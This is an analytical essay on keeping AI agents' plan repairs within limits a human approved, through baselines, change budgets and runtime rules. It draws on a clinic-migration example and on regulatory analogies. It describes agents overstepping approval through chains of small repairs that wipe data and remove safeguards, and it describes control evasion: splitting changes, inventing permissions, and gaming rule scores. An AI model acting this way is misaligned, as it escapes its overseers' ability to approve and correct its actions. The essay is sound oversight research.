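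With that exemption, the better plan is 6 from the baseline, which is within the limit, so the agent could go ahead without asking. It would wipe the old system, but only once a full backup was off-site and a nurse had looked at the sample. The clinic would be much safer than under the original chain of repairs, but the manager would still have lost the 30 days of access without agreeing to it.

The penalties that make an ordinary planner find the most stable repair will also make it find this plan, if the designer gives it P0 as the old plan. The closest plan may still be unacceptable, because events on a bad enough weekend could force a distance of 10. The planner may also miss a closer plan and so report some avoidable distance as forced.

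Repeated changes to a plan are also hard on the people who have to follow it. If the off-site connection kept failing and recovering, an agent that always went back towards P0 would keep changing the plan. A nurse who has been told twice to stay at home and twice to come in may reasonably prefer a plan slightly further from the original.

### Comparing the result with what the person wanted

A plan can keep nearly all its approved actions and still miss the purpose of the work. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, a system Meta uses to compare finished code with the reason a developer wanted it.

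ARCTIC first infers the developer's intent from sources such as the conversation with the coding agent, linked documents and the description of the change, but not from the code. Another program then reads only the code and lists what the change does. A language model compares this list with the intent and gives a drift score from 0 to 100, which falls into one of five categories from perfect alignment to major drift. Keeping the code out of the first step matters because a model given the code could infer that the developer wanted whatever the agent wrote.

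On 118 code changes, ARCTIC's categories agreed closely with those of human raters (0.907 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and large disagreements count most). This score overstates ARCTIC's precision. It recognised 83 per cent of the changes that people had rated as perfectly aligned and 84 per cent of those with major drift, but only 35 per cent of the moderate cases and 36 per cent of the significant ones. A chain of small repairs passes through those middle categories on its way to major drift, and that is when a manager would most want a warning.

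Seeing the score seemed to help developers. Between one version of a change and the next, those who saw it reduced drift by 5.76 points more than those who didn't. But developers chose whether to use the interface that showed the score, so the more careful ones may have been more likely to see it. The difference was borderline in a second statistical test (p = 0.063).

Meta also let some developers use ARCTIC to review their own changes and submit them without a colleague reviewing them first. Maddila and colleagues report no defects traced to these changes, but developers later undid 0.33 per cent of them, compared with 0.17 per cent of changes in general.

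ARCTIC's main weakness for this purpose is that it has to infer its baseline, partly from the agent's own replies and any plan the agent wrote. If the clinic's agent had argued convincingly on Saturday that a local disk would do, a system like this might have inferred on Sunday that the manager had wanted a local backup. A stored approval avoids this problem because it records what the manager agreed to. ARCTIC also checks finished work, which suits code that a developer can still correct, but the clinic needed the comparison before the wipe.

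### When the approved plan is out of date

A large distance from the baseline can be a sign of good work. If the clinic's server had caught fire on Saturday, the best plan for Sunday would have shared almost nothing with the one the manager approved. The web agents described earlier completed more of their subgoals after moving away from a human reference plan. In Liu and colleagues' system, some successful agents left the standard outline because the advising model had suggested extra tests. Maddila and colleagues deliberately don't penalise useful additions, such as adding a missing check for an empty value.

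The objection is a good reason not to reject plans automatically for being far from the baseline, but a weaker reason not to ask the manager about them. When the agent exceeds the limit, the manager can still approve the new plan, and separating forced from avoidable distance makes that decision easier. If all the distance is forced, the manager only has to decide whether the job is still worth doing this way. If some is avoidable, the manager can ask the agent to restore the missing actions.

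Some of these interruptions will still waste the manager's time. A designer could avoid a few of them by counting removals separately from additions. For example, a second backup adds 1 to the distance but removes nothing the manager approved.

People also change their minds, and then the stored plan itself is wrong. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned 125 tasks, including programming, arithmetic and database queries, into conversations in which a simulated user added, replaced and withdrew requirements. Each conversation ended with the same requirements as a direct version of the task. Eight models fully solved between 58 and 64 per cent of the tasks when given the final requirements directly, but only 18 to 26 per cent after the conversations with the most changes.

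The length of the conversations explains little of the drop. In one comparison, a model averaged 0.78 on the direct tasks, 0.73 in long conversations where nothing changed, and 0.47 in equally long conversations with changes.

Chen's remedy of reinserting a rule's exact wording would make matters worse if the user had withdrawn the rule. Deleting only the withdrawn words may not be enough, because the agent may already have drawn conclusions or made plans based on them. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that keeps a list of the requirements still in force and removes the withdrawn ones along with anything that followed from them. The tool raised one model's average score from 0.37 to 0.47. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.55, still far below the 0.78 for direct tasks. Even a correct list did not fully undo the influence of an old conversation that the model could still see.

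The baseline therefore has to change when the manager changes the plan, but only in the part the manager mentioned. Suppose the manager phones after the fourth repair and says that the clinic no longer needs 30 days of access to the old system. The software removes that action from the baseline, and the agent removes it from the current plan. The distance between the two plans is still 6, because the other three replacements remain unapproved. The manager did not approve wiping the old system, so if the agent later added that action, the distance would rise to 7 and the agent would have to ask.

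Treating the phone call as approval of everything in the current plan would be simpler, but it would reduce the distance to 0 and turn a remark about the old system into permission for the agent to do without the nurse.

### Small changes that matter

A baseline limit can also let the worst change through. Suppose the weekend had only three failures: the off-site connection, the small disk and the lack of server space. The agent backs up two years of records to a local disk and plans to wipe the old system after loading, which would leave the older records with no second copy. Two new actions have replaced two approved ones, so the distance is 4, within the limit of 6.

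A written requirement to keep a second copy of every record would prevent this. But the distance limit is useful mainly for requirements nobody thought to write down, and here it fails to catch a violation of one.

Regulators of medical devices also have to decide which small changes matter. In the United States, a company can bring many devices to market through an application called a 510(k), and it may need to file a new one if it later changes the device. *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing* (2017), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), advises companies that the decision should depend on whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for better or worse. The agency warns that even a subtle change to a device's label can have a significant effect.

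Whether a change needs new approval can also depend on its direction. A company that relabels a single-use device as reusable will probably need a new clearance, but one that relabels a reusable device as single-use probably won't, because the FDA has already considered the risks of using it once. Plan distance doesn't reflect this difference. Since d(P, Q) always equals d(Q, P), replacing a nurse with a script counts the same as replacing a script with a nurse.

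The clinic could use this approach without writing a full set of constraints. The manager could mark four lines as safeguards when approving the plan: the backup, the nurse's check, the full comparison and the 30 days of access. Any repair that removed or weakened a safeguard would go to the manager, whatever its distance from the approved plan, while the agent could repair the other six actions within the ordinary limits. Marking the four lines takes less than a minute, but the approach works only if the manager recognises which lines are safeguards.

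### Moving the baseline

The check becomes useless if the software treats each accepted repair as the new baseline, because the measured distance then never exceeds the size of one repair, however long the chain becomes. This can happen by accident, for instance if a program saves the latest valid plan over the old file.

The clearance of American medical devices is a real example of such a chain. To get 510(k) clearance, a company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market by resembling an even earlier device, and so on back to devices sold before 1976, when the system began. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) explains that a device could serve as a predicate even after its maker had voluntarily recalled it.

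*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain, the ancestry of the DePuy ASR XL hip implant, through 95 devices over more than five decades. The FDA cleared the implant, in which metal moves against metal, in July 2008 without a clinical study. About 13 per cent of patients needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general, and DePuy recalled the implant worldwide in 2010.

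Comparing one device with the next hid two problems. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), the clearance relied on three features of the implant. Each resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. Similarly, the clinic's two-year backup and its wipe of the old system each seemed acceptable until the agent combined them.

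The other problem is that an original baseline is only as good as the decision that approved it. The chain ended with three hip implants from before 1976, which manufacturers had long since discontinued because so many patients needed repeat operations. Nobody had ever tested these implants in the way the law now expects for a new high-risk device. Comparing the ASR XL directly with them would therefore not have shown that it was safe.

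In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) studied the Da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009. Its ancestry contains 50 devices in 15 product categories, including a 1981 system for freezing tissue and a product that the FDA classes as surgical gauze. "Predicate creep" can occur when many small differences build up along such a chain. Lefkovich and Rothenberg look for it by noting where a new product category appears, which is quicker than comparing every technical detail. This shows where a device has changed in kind, but not whether the change did harm.

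A baseline is hard to reconstruct if nobody saved it. For *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, researchers started with 77 meshes and followed 771 links among 477 devices, working from each device's summary document. Some summaries didn't name a predicate (the earlier device a new one is compared with), so the researchers couldn't trace those devices any further. An agent's log may be easier to search than these documents, but it is even easier to store the ten approved actions at the start.

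The FDA's guidance is stricter for a company that keeps changing its own device. With each change, the company should compare the device with the most recently cleared version, not the previous version. When the combined effect of the changes crosses the threshold, the company should file a new application, even if no single change would have required one. The application should also describe relevant smaller changes made since the last clearance. This is almost the same as the baseline check, but it uses a judgement about risk instead of a number. The guidance isn't binding, and the company makes the first assessment itself.

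Congress wrote a similar rule into law in December 2022. The FDA can agree in advance to a plan for future changes to a device, and the company may make those changes without a new application each time. Under the U.S. Code, however, only the version that the FDA cleared or approved before those changes can serve as the predicate for another device.

Under both rules, the baseline still moves when the FDA grants a new clearance, and that clearance may again rest on similarity to an earlier device. A new approval ends the drift only if someone has judged the whole device, or the whole plan, on its merits.

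As a further safeguard, American defence programmes keep their original baseline even after a new one is approved. The Nunn-McCurdy Act requires the Department of Defense to tell Congress when the cost per unit of a major weapon grows too much. The department could once avoid a breach by revising the baseline, so Congress added the original estimate as a second point of comparison. The department must now report growth of 15 per cent over the current baseline or 30 per cent over the original one, according to both the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) and GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011). In the first annual reports under the new rule, 13 of 17 breaches were against the original baseline.

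The clinic could need both comparisons even if its manager is conscientious. Suppose the agent asks for approval after the third and sixth repairs, showing the manager only what has changed since the last approval. The first set of changes has a distance of 4 and the second a distance of 6, both within the baseline limit. The manager approves them, and each approved plan becomes the new baseline. The manager would need the original copy to see that the plan is now at a distance of 10 from the first approved plan and has lost every safeguard.

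## Limiting the total amount of change

A change budget limits total change across all repairs since the last approval. The baseline limit from the last section is one form. A designer can also cap accumulated change, which includes repairs that the agent later undid. The clinic's agent has to stop at a different repair under each form, even when both limits are 6.

### Two ways to keep the account

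The software that stores the approved baseline P0 also keeps the current plan P and a running total S, which starts at 0. When the agent proposes to replace P with a new version Q, the software takes four steps:

1. It measures the size of the repair, d(P, Q), and the new distance from the baseline, d(P0, Q).
2. It adds the size of the repair to the running total, giving S + d(P, Q).
3. It compares the result with the limit, B. A *distance budget* requires d(P0, Q) ≤ B. An *accumulation budget* requires S + d(P, Q) ≤ B.
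4. If the repair fits, Q becomes the current plan and the new total replaces S. If it doesn't, both stay as they were, and the agent looks for a smaller repair or asks the manager.

| Repair | Distance from the baseline | Accumulated change | Distance budget of 6 | Accumulation budget of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back up to a local disk | 2 | 2 | Proceed | Proceed |
| Back up only the last two years | 2 | 4 | Proceed | Proceed |
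| Load only a sample into the test copy | 4 | 6 | Proceed | Proceed |
| Replace the nurse with a script | 6 | 8 | Proceed | Stop |
| Wipe the old system after loading | 8 | 10 | Stop | |

The accumulation budget stops the agent one repair earlier because it counts the second repair, which replaced one substitute with a worse one. The distance budget does not count that repair. An agent could go from a full local backup to two years of records, then one year, then one month, then a list of patients' names, and the distance from the baseline would stay at 2 throughout, while accumulated change would reach 10.

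An accumulation budget also ends loops. Every repair that changes the plan adds at least 1 to the total, so a limit of 6 allows at most six such repairs. Under a distance budget, an agent could switch between two backup methods forever.

### Why splitting a change does not make it cheaper

The triangle inequality implies that accumulated change is never smaller than the distance from the baseline. Following a single action through the chain also shows how large the gap between the two is.

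Each time a repair adds or removes the action, accumulated change grows by 1. If the action is in only one of the plans P0 and Pt, repairs have added or removed it an odd number of times, which means at least once. It then adds 1 to the distance. If it is in both plans or in neither, repairs have added or removed it an even number of times, possibly zero, and it adds nothing to the distance. Summing over all actions gives:

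accumulated change = distance from the baseline + 2 × number of changes undone

For the clinic's whole chain, the equation is 12 = 10 + 2 × 1, where the one change undone is the full local backup. The equation also means that an accumulation budget of 6 keeps the distance at 6 or less, even if somebody loses the copy of P0.

Suppose the agent goes from plan P to plan R through an intermediate plan Q. By the triangle inequality, d(P, Q) + d(Q, R) is at least d(P, R), so the two smaller repairs add up to at least as much change as the single large one. The same argument applies to each further split. An agent can get a change of 4 past a per-repair limit of 2 by making it in two halves, but the change uses at least 4 of an accumulation budget either way. The budget therefore closes the gap that Kurady and colleagues described, in which no step checks the sum.

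Combining repairs can reduce the total change. If the agent had measured the disk before changing the plan, it could have gone straight from the off-site backup to the two-year backup, for a total change of 2 instead of 4. This gives the agent a reasonable incentive to investigate before making a repair.

A designer can easily lose this protection by changing how repairs count toward the limit. If each repair counts as the square of its size, to discourage large repairs, then one repair of 4 counts as 16 but two repairs of 2 count as only 8 together. Exempting small repairs is worse. If repairs of 2 or less didn't count, the clinic's whole chain would add nothing to the total.

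### Public contracts

European Union procurement law limits some contract changes individually and others by their total. Public bodies usually have to let companies compete for a contract, and large changes afterwards could give the winner work that no other company had a chance to bid for. Article 72 of *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), as it stood at the end of 2020, sets out which changes the parties may make without a new competition.

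The directive lets a buyer change a contract to deal with a problem that a diligent buyer could not have foreseen, provided the contract keeps its overall nature. Each such change may raise the price by up to 50 per cent of the contract's original value. Suppose a town hires a builder for €10 million, and three unforeseeable problems each add €4 million. Every change is within the limit, but the final price is €22 million. The directive forbids successive changes "aimed at circumventing" its rules, but this clause depends on intent, so it would not prohibit a series of changes that each had an honest reason.

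The parties may also make small changes without any such reason. These must stay below 10 per cent of the initial contract value for goods and services, or 15 per cent for building works, and also below a fixed sum. The directive applies both limits to the combined total of successive changes, their "net cumulative value". If three changes to the town's contract each add €600,000, the third brings the total to €1.8 million, or 18 per cent. The town then needs another legal ground for the change, or a new competition.

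Because the value is net, reductions presumably offset additions. If the town adds a €1 million car park and drops €1 million of classrooms, the total is 0, whereas the plan distance would be 2. Under the directive, catching such swaps takes judgement about whether the contract's overall nature has changed, which even these small changes must not do.

A designer might copy this arrangement by setting a total limit on repairs an agent makes for convenience and only a per-repair limit on repairs forced by outside events. This would not have helped the clinic, because all six repairs responded to real, unforeseen failures and none would have counted toward the total limit.

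### A share of the remaining margin

At American nuclear plants, the increase in radiation dose that a change may cause shrinks as the calculated dose nears the legal limit. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a plant's owner can make many changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but not one that would cause more than a minimal increase in the radiation dose from an accident. Under the NRC's explanation of the rule in the Federal Register (1999), an increase is minimal if it uses no more than 10 per cent of the remaining margin, the gap between the currently calculated dose and the legal limit. The final draft of the industry's guidance, NEI 96-07, uses the same figure, and the NRC endorsed the guidance in November 2000.

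One example in the draft, NEI (2000), concerns control-room operators who would receive a dose of 4 rem in an accident, against a limit of 5. Each change may use up to a tenth of the remaining margin, so the first may add 0.1 rem, the second 0.09 and the third 0.081. If every change uses its full allowance, 0.9^n of the original margin is left after n changes, so the dose approaches the limit but never reaches it. After 20 changes, 12 per cent of the margin is left and the dose is 4.88 rem.

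The same guidance contains another 10 per cent rule, which has the opposite effect. If the owner calculates how often an accident is likely to happen, a change may raise that frequency by up to 10 per cent of its value before the change, so the permitted increases grow.

| Changes at the full allowance | Dose margin left | Accident frequency compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.1 times |
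| 5 | 59% | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 35% | 2.6 times |
| 20 | 12% | 6.7 times |

The 10 per cent rule alone would let an accident's frequency grow indefinitely in the second chain, but other requirements limit it. For example, the owner needs approval for a change that moves an accident into a more frequent category, such as from once in a plant's lifetime to once a year.

Both rules start from the plant as it is now, not as the NRC first licensed it. The dose rule still limits the whole chain because the legal limit is fixed. For some accidents, a lower guideline value ends the chain sooner. Suppose a fuel-handling accident would give someone at the plant's boundary a thyroid dose of 25 rem, and the legal limit is 300. One change could raise the dose to 52.5 rem. A second change that used the full 10 per cent of the remaining gap would raise it to 77.25, which is above the guideline value of 75,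 so the owner would need approval.

The guidance also makes an exception for plants already above the guideline value. They may add up to 0.1 rem with a change, and the wording does not limit how often they may do so. Small repairs that don't count toward a limit create the same problem, though the NRC regards increases of this size as within the error of the calculation.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to revise 10 CFR 50.59. Its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let owners use an overall estimate of a plant's risk to judge changes in the likelihood of accidents and malfunctions, but would keep the dose criteria. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the agency aimed to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

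A shrinking allowance suits radiation doses better than short plans, because a dose can change by a tiny amount but a plan changes by whole actions. Ten per cent of a budget of 6 is 0.6, which is too little for any repair. If each repair could use a third of what was left, the first could use 2 and the next 1.33, which would be enough to delete the nurse's check but not to replace the nurse.

Any budget can create this incentive when little of it is left. One solution is to count either the actions removed or the actions added, whichever number is larger. A deletion and a replacement then each use 1 unit of the budget. Splitting a repair still saves nothing, because the smaller repairs must together remove and add at least as many actions as the single one.

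### Setting and renewing the limit

The size of the budget largely determines how often the agent interrupts the manager. Suppose weekend moves have two failures on average, failures occur independently, and each leads to a repair of 2. An accumulation budget of 4 would then stop the agent on 32 per cent of weekends, a budget of 6 on 14 per cent, and a budget of 8 on 5 per cent. A clinic could use its own records to calculate how many phone calls to expect, but it could not work out from this how much change is safe.

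If the limit is a percentage of the plan, it should be calculated from the plan first approved, as the European limits are from the contract's original value. Otherwise an agent would raise its own limit whenever it added actions.

Only the manager should be able to renew the budget, and only by approving the whole current plan. A budget of 6 that refilled automatically at midnight would allow a total of 12 over the weekend. The agent should not be able to write to the account, because it might invent a renewal, as some of Chu's agents invented permissions.

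Delegation can multiply the budget too. If the clinic's agent divided the move among three helpers and gave each a budget of 6, together they could change 18. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) avoids this by having all the agents that work for a person or organisation share one account. The account measures possible loss instead of change to a plan. Before an agent does something that nobody can fully undo, such as paying money or deleting data, the software estimates the loss that would remain and refuses the action if it would take the account's total over the limit.

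In a controlled study, Mohammadi compared this account with separate checks on one action at a time. The separate checks let groups of agents exceed the risk limit by up to 48 times, while the account kept every run within the limit if it was charged correctly. Mohammadi calls pricing the central open problem. Losses differ in kind and can depend on each other, and whoever declares the price may have a reason to understate it.

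### Why counting actions is not enough

A clinic that found a budget of 6 too strict might double it to 12. Whether the budget limited distance or accumulated change, it would then allow all six repairs, because the chain ends at a distance of 10 and an accumulated change of 12. The agent would stay within its budget and still leave the older records without a second copy.

One response is to charge more for steps that nobody can reverse. Each action a gets a weight w(a), and the charge for a repair becomes:

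weighted distance = sum of w(a) over the actions that appear in only one of the two plans

The earlier proofs still hold because an action's full weight counts each time a repair adds or removes it. If wiping the old system has a weight of 6 and every other action has a weight of 1, the fifth repair counts as a change of 7. It would bring the distance to 13 and the accumulated change to 15, so a budget of 12 on either one would stop the agent.

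However, an agent that has used none of its budget of 12 could still wipe the old system as its first repair of the weekend. The right weight for a repair also depends on the rest of the plan. Wiping the old system is fairly safe if a full backup is off-site and very dangerous if the only backup covers two years, so no fixed weight suits both cases. Dependent losses like this one make Mohammadi's weights hard to set.

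If the manager has marked a safeguard, as in the last section, there is no need to set how much of the budget changing it would use, because the agent has to ask first however much is left. The nuclear guidance treats a whole class of changes this way. NEI explains that an owner needs approval for any change that reduces the redundancy, diversity, separation or independence of equipment important to safety. The off-site backup gave the clinic separation, and the 30 days of access gave it redundancy. Under a similar rule, the agent would have had to phone on Saturday morning, before its first repair. Protecting more actions therefore means more interruptions, and a manager who protected all ten would be back to approving every repair.

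A written requirement is more flexible because it protects a result instead of a step. The earlier example, "keep a full copy of the records outside the new system for 30 days", would stop the agent at the fifth repair, whatever its budget. It would still let the agent wipe the old system if the agent had put a full backup somewhere safe.

Such a requirement doesn't protect the nurse's check or the full comparison. A budget can stop the agent after several changes that no requirement covers, so the clinic has a good reason to use both.

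### Rules about everything the agent has done

Some requirements depend on what the agent did earlier. *Securing Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that allocates capacity on a mobile network. The agent gradually lowers the emergency services' priority, and each change passes its own check, but the network then misses its deadline for restoring their service.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, March 2026) proposes a general form for rules of this kind. It calls the full sequence of an agent's steps its *execution path*. Before each new step, software outside the agent evaluates every rule using the agent's identity, its path so far, the proposed step, and facts shared across the organisation's agents. Each rule gives the probability that the step would break it. The software then lets the step through, pauses the agent to give it a hint or ask a person,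 or blocks the step and ends the task.

A rule can stop a high-risk agent from sending anything outside the organisation unless a human approval appears earlier in the path. Ordinary access permissions can't express this rule, because they usually depend only on who is acting and the type of action. Instructions to the agent can make a violation less likely but can't prevent one.

Either change budget would fit this scheme. The software can keep a few running values instead of rereading the whole path each time, and the clinic's total S could be one of them. The rule would return 1 if a repair exceeded the budget and 0 otherwise. The closest rule that Kaptein and colleagues describe limits the number of steps, and its score rises steadily to 1 at the maximum.

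They combine the separate scores into the probability that the step breaks at least one rule:

v = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pk)

With ten rules that each give a score of 0.05, v is about 0.40. Many low scores could therefore block a harmless step, which Kaptein and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Another is drift, in which each step may score below the threshold for action while the agent gradually moves away from where it began. They say that detecting drift requires a baseline and a criterion for when it matters. A distance budget provides both for a plan, though the criterion is only as good as the chosen limit.

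The paper contains no experiments, and two of its three authors work at Kyvvu, which develops software of this kind. Its scheme also assumes that agents don't plan around the rules, which the authors call a fragile assumption. An agent that could see its own scores might learn to achieve a forbidden result through steps that each score low.

No published experiment seems to have tested either change budget on an AI agent that repairs its plan. Tewari's suggestion to charge each revision for its plan distance rests on theory. Mohammadi tested a limit on losses, and *DreamGuard* (2026) interrupts an agent when its accumulated risk grows too high, but neither limits plan distance. It is therefore unknown what limit would stop harmful chains without stopping too many harmless ones, or whether agents under a budget would start to prefer repairs that change the plan only slightly but remove safeguards.

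### Undoing a bad repair

Accumulation budgets also count the changes an agent makes to correct its mistakes. Suppose the clinic's agent has made three repairs and used its whole budget of 6 when the off-site connection comes back. Restoring the off-site backup would bring the plan closer to what the manager approved, but it would also exceed the budget, so the clinic keeps the worse backup if the manager doesn't answer the phone.

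According to the Federal Register, people who commented on the NRC's draft rule raised a similar complaint, that an owner who had made a plant safer might later need approval for a change that would otherwise not have needed it. Suppose a change would raise a plant's calculated dose to 50 rem, against the limit of 300. If the current dose is 25 rem, the increase is 25, within the allowance of 27.5. If the owner had first lowered the dose to 20 rem, the increase would be 30, above the new allowance of 28. The final rule still measures from the current dose, so the complaint still applies.

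The simplest remedy is to charge only for changes that move an action away from its status in P0. Removing an approved action or adding a new one costs 1, while restoring an approved action or removing an added one is free. The total then comes out exactly halfway between the two original measures:

charge for moving away = (accumulated change + distance from the baseline) / 2

For the clinic's chain, this is (12 + 10) / 2 = 11. A budget of 6 would still stop the agent at the fourth repair, when the total would reach 7. The drawback is that replacing one substitute with a worse one counts as 1 instead of 2, so the agent could weaken the backup more often before it had to ask.

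If a more lenient designer also subtracts a repair's full original amount from the total whenever the agent undoes it, the total always equals the plan's distance from the baseline. The accumulation budget then becomes a distance budget, and the agent can again weaken the backup repeatedly without using any more of the budget.

Undoing a repair in the plan also may not undo its effects in the world, as with the disk of patient records left in a drawer. The software could stop counting an undone repair toward the limit only if the substitute action has not yet run or the agent has cleaned up after it. Somebody would then have to define what counts as cleaning up for each kind of action.

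### Running out of budget halfway through

Stopping the agent is not always safe. Suppose the clinic's distance budget is 8 and the fifth repair uses the last of it. On Sunday evening, the agent finds that the full comparison will not finish until Tuesday. It cannot switch to the record count without approval, so it stops and phones the manager, who is asleep. The budget has prevented the wipe, but if nobody answers before Monday morning, reception will open with bookings still frozen.

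The risk-budgeting method in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) works differently at this point. If a step would exceed the remaining budget, the software rejects it, returns to the state before the step, rules that action out and has the agent try another. If a step would use exactly the remaining budget, the software allows it and then stops the work.

Trying another repair is sensible when a better one exists. But an agent that keeps trying until something fits the budget may end up with a repair that the software counts as too small a change, such as deleting a check. Stopping as soon as the budget reaches 0 could also leave bookings frozen or a load half finished.

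A designer could hold some of the budget in reserve. Before the agent started an operation that it shouldn't leave half done, such as the main load, the software would check that enough budget remained for the repairs the operation might need. If too little remained, the agent would have to phone the manager before starting, perhaps on Saturday afternoon, when the manager was more likely to answer than later in the weekend. But on a quiet weekend, some of these calls would turn out to be unnecessary.

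The manager could also approve a retreat along with the original plan: stop the load, put the old system back into normal use, reopen bookings there and leave a message. A retreat changes a lot of the plan at once, so it has to be exempt from the budget. Otherwise, an agent with no budget left could not retreat. Wiping the old system would make a retreat impossible, so the software should require the manager's approval before the wipe, even if the agent has plenty of budget left.

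## Returning for approval, rebuilding the plan or stopping

An agent that has reached its limit can ask the manager to accept the repaired plan, build a new plan and ask about that one, or stop and put things back as they were. The clinic's agent would face this choice just before the main load, when it learns that the server cannot run both systems. Theory is more useful than experiments for the agent's decision about what to propose, and the reverse is true for the manager's judgment of the proposal, though one of those experiments has not held up.

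### When a fresh plan beats another repair

Tewari starts from the share of the remaining plan that a failure damages. This share, the *depth* d, is the number of broken actions and actions downstream of them, divided by the number of actions left. The three possible responses are then worth:

repair = V − Δ(d) − cR(d) − σ × δR(d) × n

replan = V − cP − σ × δP × n

abandon = W

V is the value of completing the best plan now available. A repaired plan may fall short of that plan by Δ(d), and working out the repair takes effort cR(d). Both amounts grow with depth d. A fresh plan has no shortfall and takes a fixed effort, cP. The final term in the first two lines is the loss from changing the plan, where n is the number of remaining actions, δR and δP are the plan distances per action, and σ is the *stability price*, the loss that each unit of plan distance causes for people and other agents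 who relied on the old plan. W is the value of giving up or handing the matter to a person.

Repair is worth less as the damage deepens, while the value of a fresh plan stays the same. The best policy is therefore to repair the plan when the damage is shallower than some threshold. When the damage is deeper, the best policy is to replan, or to abandon the goal if W is higher than the value of a fresh plan.

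In Tewari's main example, 30 actions remain and V is 40, in arbitrary units. Producing a fresh plan subtracts 3 from this value and changes 0.8 × 30 = 24 units of plan distance. For repairs, cR is 6d^1.2, Δ is 8d^1.5 and δR is 0.25d. Abandoning is worth 30. At a stability price of 0.25, a fresh plan is worth 40 − 3 − 6 = 31. A repair is worth 39.2 if a tenth of the plan is damaged (d = 0.1), 33.6 if half is, and 28.2 if four-fifths is. Repair and a fresh plan are worth the same at a depth of about 0.65.

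| Cost of a fresh plan | Stability price | Value of a fresh plan | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 37 | Repair up to a depth of 0.32, then replan |
| 3 | 0.25 | 31 | Repair up to 0.65, then replan |
| 3 | 0.5 | 25 | Repair up to 0.64, then abandon |
| 0.1 | 0 | 39.9 | Repair up to 0.02, then replan |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 33.9 | Repair up to 0.48, then replan |

The fourth row shows what happens when language models make fresh plans almost free. One broken action out of 30 is already a depth of 0.03, so the agent replans whenever anything breaks. A fresh plan is at least as good as a repaired one by definition, and if it also costs nothing, only the stability price can count against it. (If small repairs are free too and lose nothing, the agent has no reason to prefer either.)

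Tewari also gives the price at which a worse repaired plan is still worth keeping:

σ* = (Δ(d) + cR(d) − cP) / (n × (δP − δR(d)))

For a half-damaged plan in the example, this is 0.12 when a fresh plan costs 3 and 0.27 when it costs nothing. If a designer never updates the price, the agent will therefore keep less of its plans as planning gets cheaper.

Setting a very high penalty on fresh plans causes a different problem. Above 0.67, a repair beats a fresh plan at every depth. A designer might set the penalty that high to protect the manager's approval, but the agent would then never rebuild the plan and would keep patching it until it gave up.

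The value of stopping, W, changes during a job. At the clinic, W is high on Saturday afternoon because the old system still works and the agent can reopen bookings in a minute. W falls after the wipe, when there is no old system to go back to. If W were 35 in the example instead of 30, an agent with a stability price of 0.25 should hand over once the depth passed 0.41, and never replan.

The shape of the plan also affects whether to repair or replace it. If 30 actions form a single chain, breaking one at random damages 15.5 actions on average, a depth of 0.52. If they form three separate chains of ten, the average is 5.5, a depth of 0.18. With no stability penalty and a penalty of 3 for making a fresh plan, a new plan is the better choice at the first depth and a repair is better at the second.

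An agent may not know the depth until it investigates. Suppose depths of 0.45 and 0.85 are equally likely and the threshold is 0.65. Finding out which is right is worth up to 1.7 units, because the answer changes what the agent should do. If both possible depths were below the threshold, the agent would repair either way, and investigating would be worth nothing in the model. The manager might still value the investigation for explaining why the plan was changing.

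All six of the clinic's repairs would probably pass this test. Each failure affected one action, and each time the agent found a substitute that let the later actions go ahead. This damage is shallow, so under the model the agent should repair the plan. The formulas so far contain no term for earlier repairs.

### Patch debt

Tewari's second model also counts the repairs since the last fresh plan, a number called *patch debt*, y. The agent incurs a penalty of Γ(y) in every period, on the assumption that a much-repaired plan is harder to adapt. A repair makes the plan fit the world again but adds 1 to the debt. Making a fresh plan incurs a larger penalty than making a repair, but it resets the debt to 0.

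If the agent keeps revising, it must eventually rebuild if the cost of the debt can grow large enough to satisfy:

Γ(y) − Γ(0) > κP + σ × δP × n − κR

Here κP and κR are the fixed costs of a fresh plan and a repair. In Tewari's example, which has only three actions, the right-hand side is 3.2 + 0.6 − 0.35 = 3.45, and each repair adds 0.09 to the cost of every later period. The condition is stricter than necessary because it compares a one-time cost with one period of a recurring cost. With the example's discount factor of 0.95, a cost of 0.09 in every period is equivalent to a single cost of 1.8 now. Two repairs would then carry a debt worth 3.6, so the agent should rebuild at the second failure if no more failures were to follow.

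But if the cost of the debt levels off below that gap, patching forever can be the best policy. Tewari also assumes that debt only rises, though a repair that simplifies the plan might reduce it.

In this model, requiring the manager to review every revision has the side effect of giving the agent a reason to tolerate a worse-fitting plan before revising it. Review adds the same fixed penalty to repairing and replanning, so it doesn't help the agent choose between them, but the agent can avoid the penalty by keeping its current plan.

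For the clinic, the main weakness is that the stability price applies to distance from the current plan. Six repairs of 2 cost 12σ in total, and nothing stops the agent from making a seventh. Patch debt doesn't measure distance from the baseline either. It falls to 0 when the agent rebuilds, even if the new plan is further from the approved one and nobody has seen it. A designer could instead charge for the change in distance from the baseline when the agent replaces plan P with plan Q:

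charge = σ × (d(P0, Q) − d(P0, P))

Over a whole chain of repairs, the intermediate distances cancel and the penalties add up to σ × d(P0, Pk). Restoring an approved action would reduce this total. But an agent that expected a large enough benefit would accept the penalty and go ahead, so a penalty cannot replace a limit.

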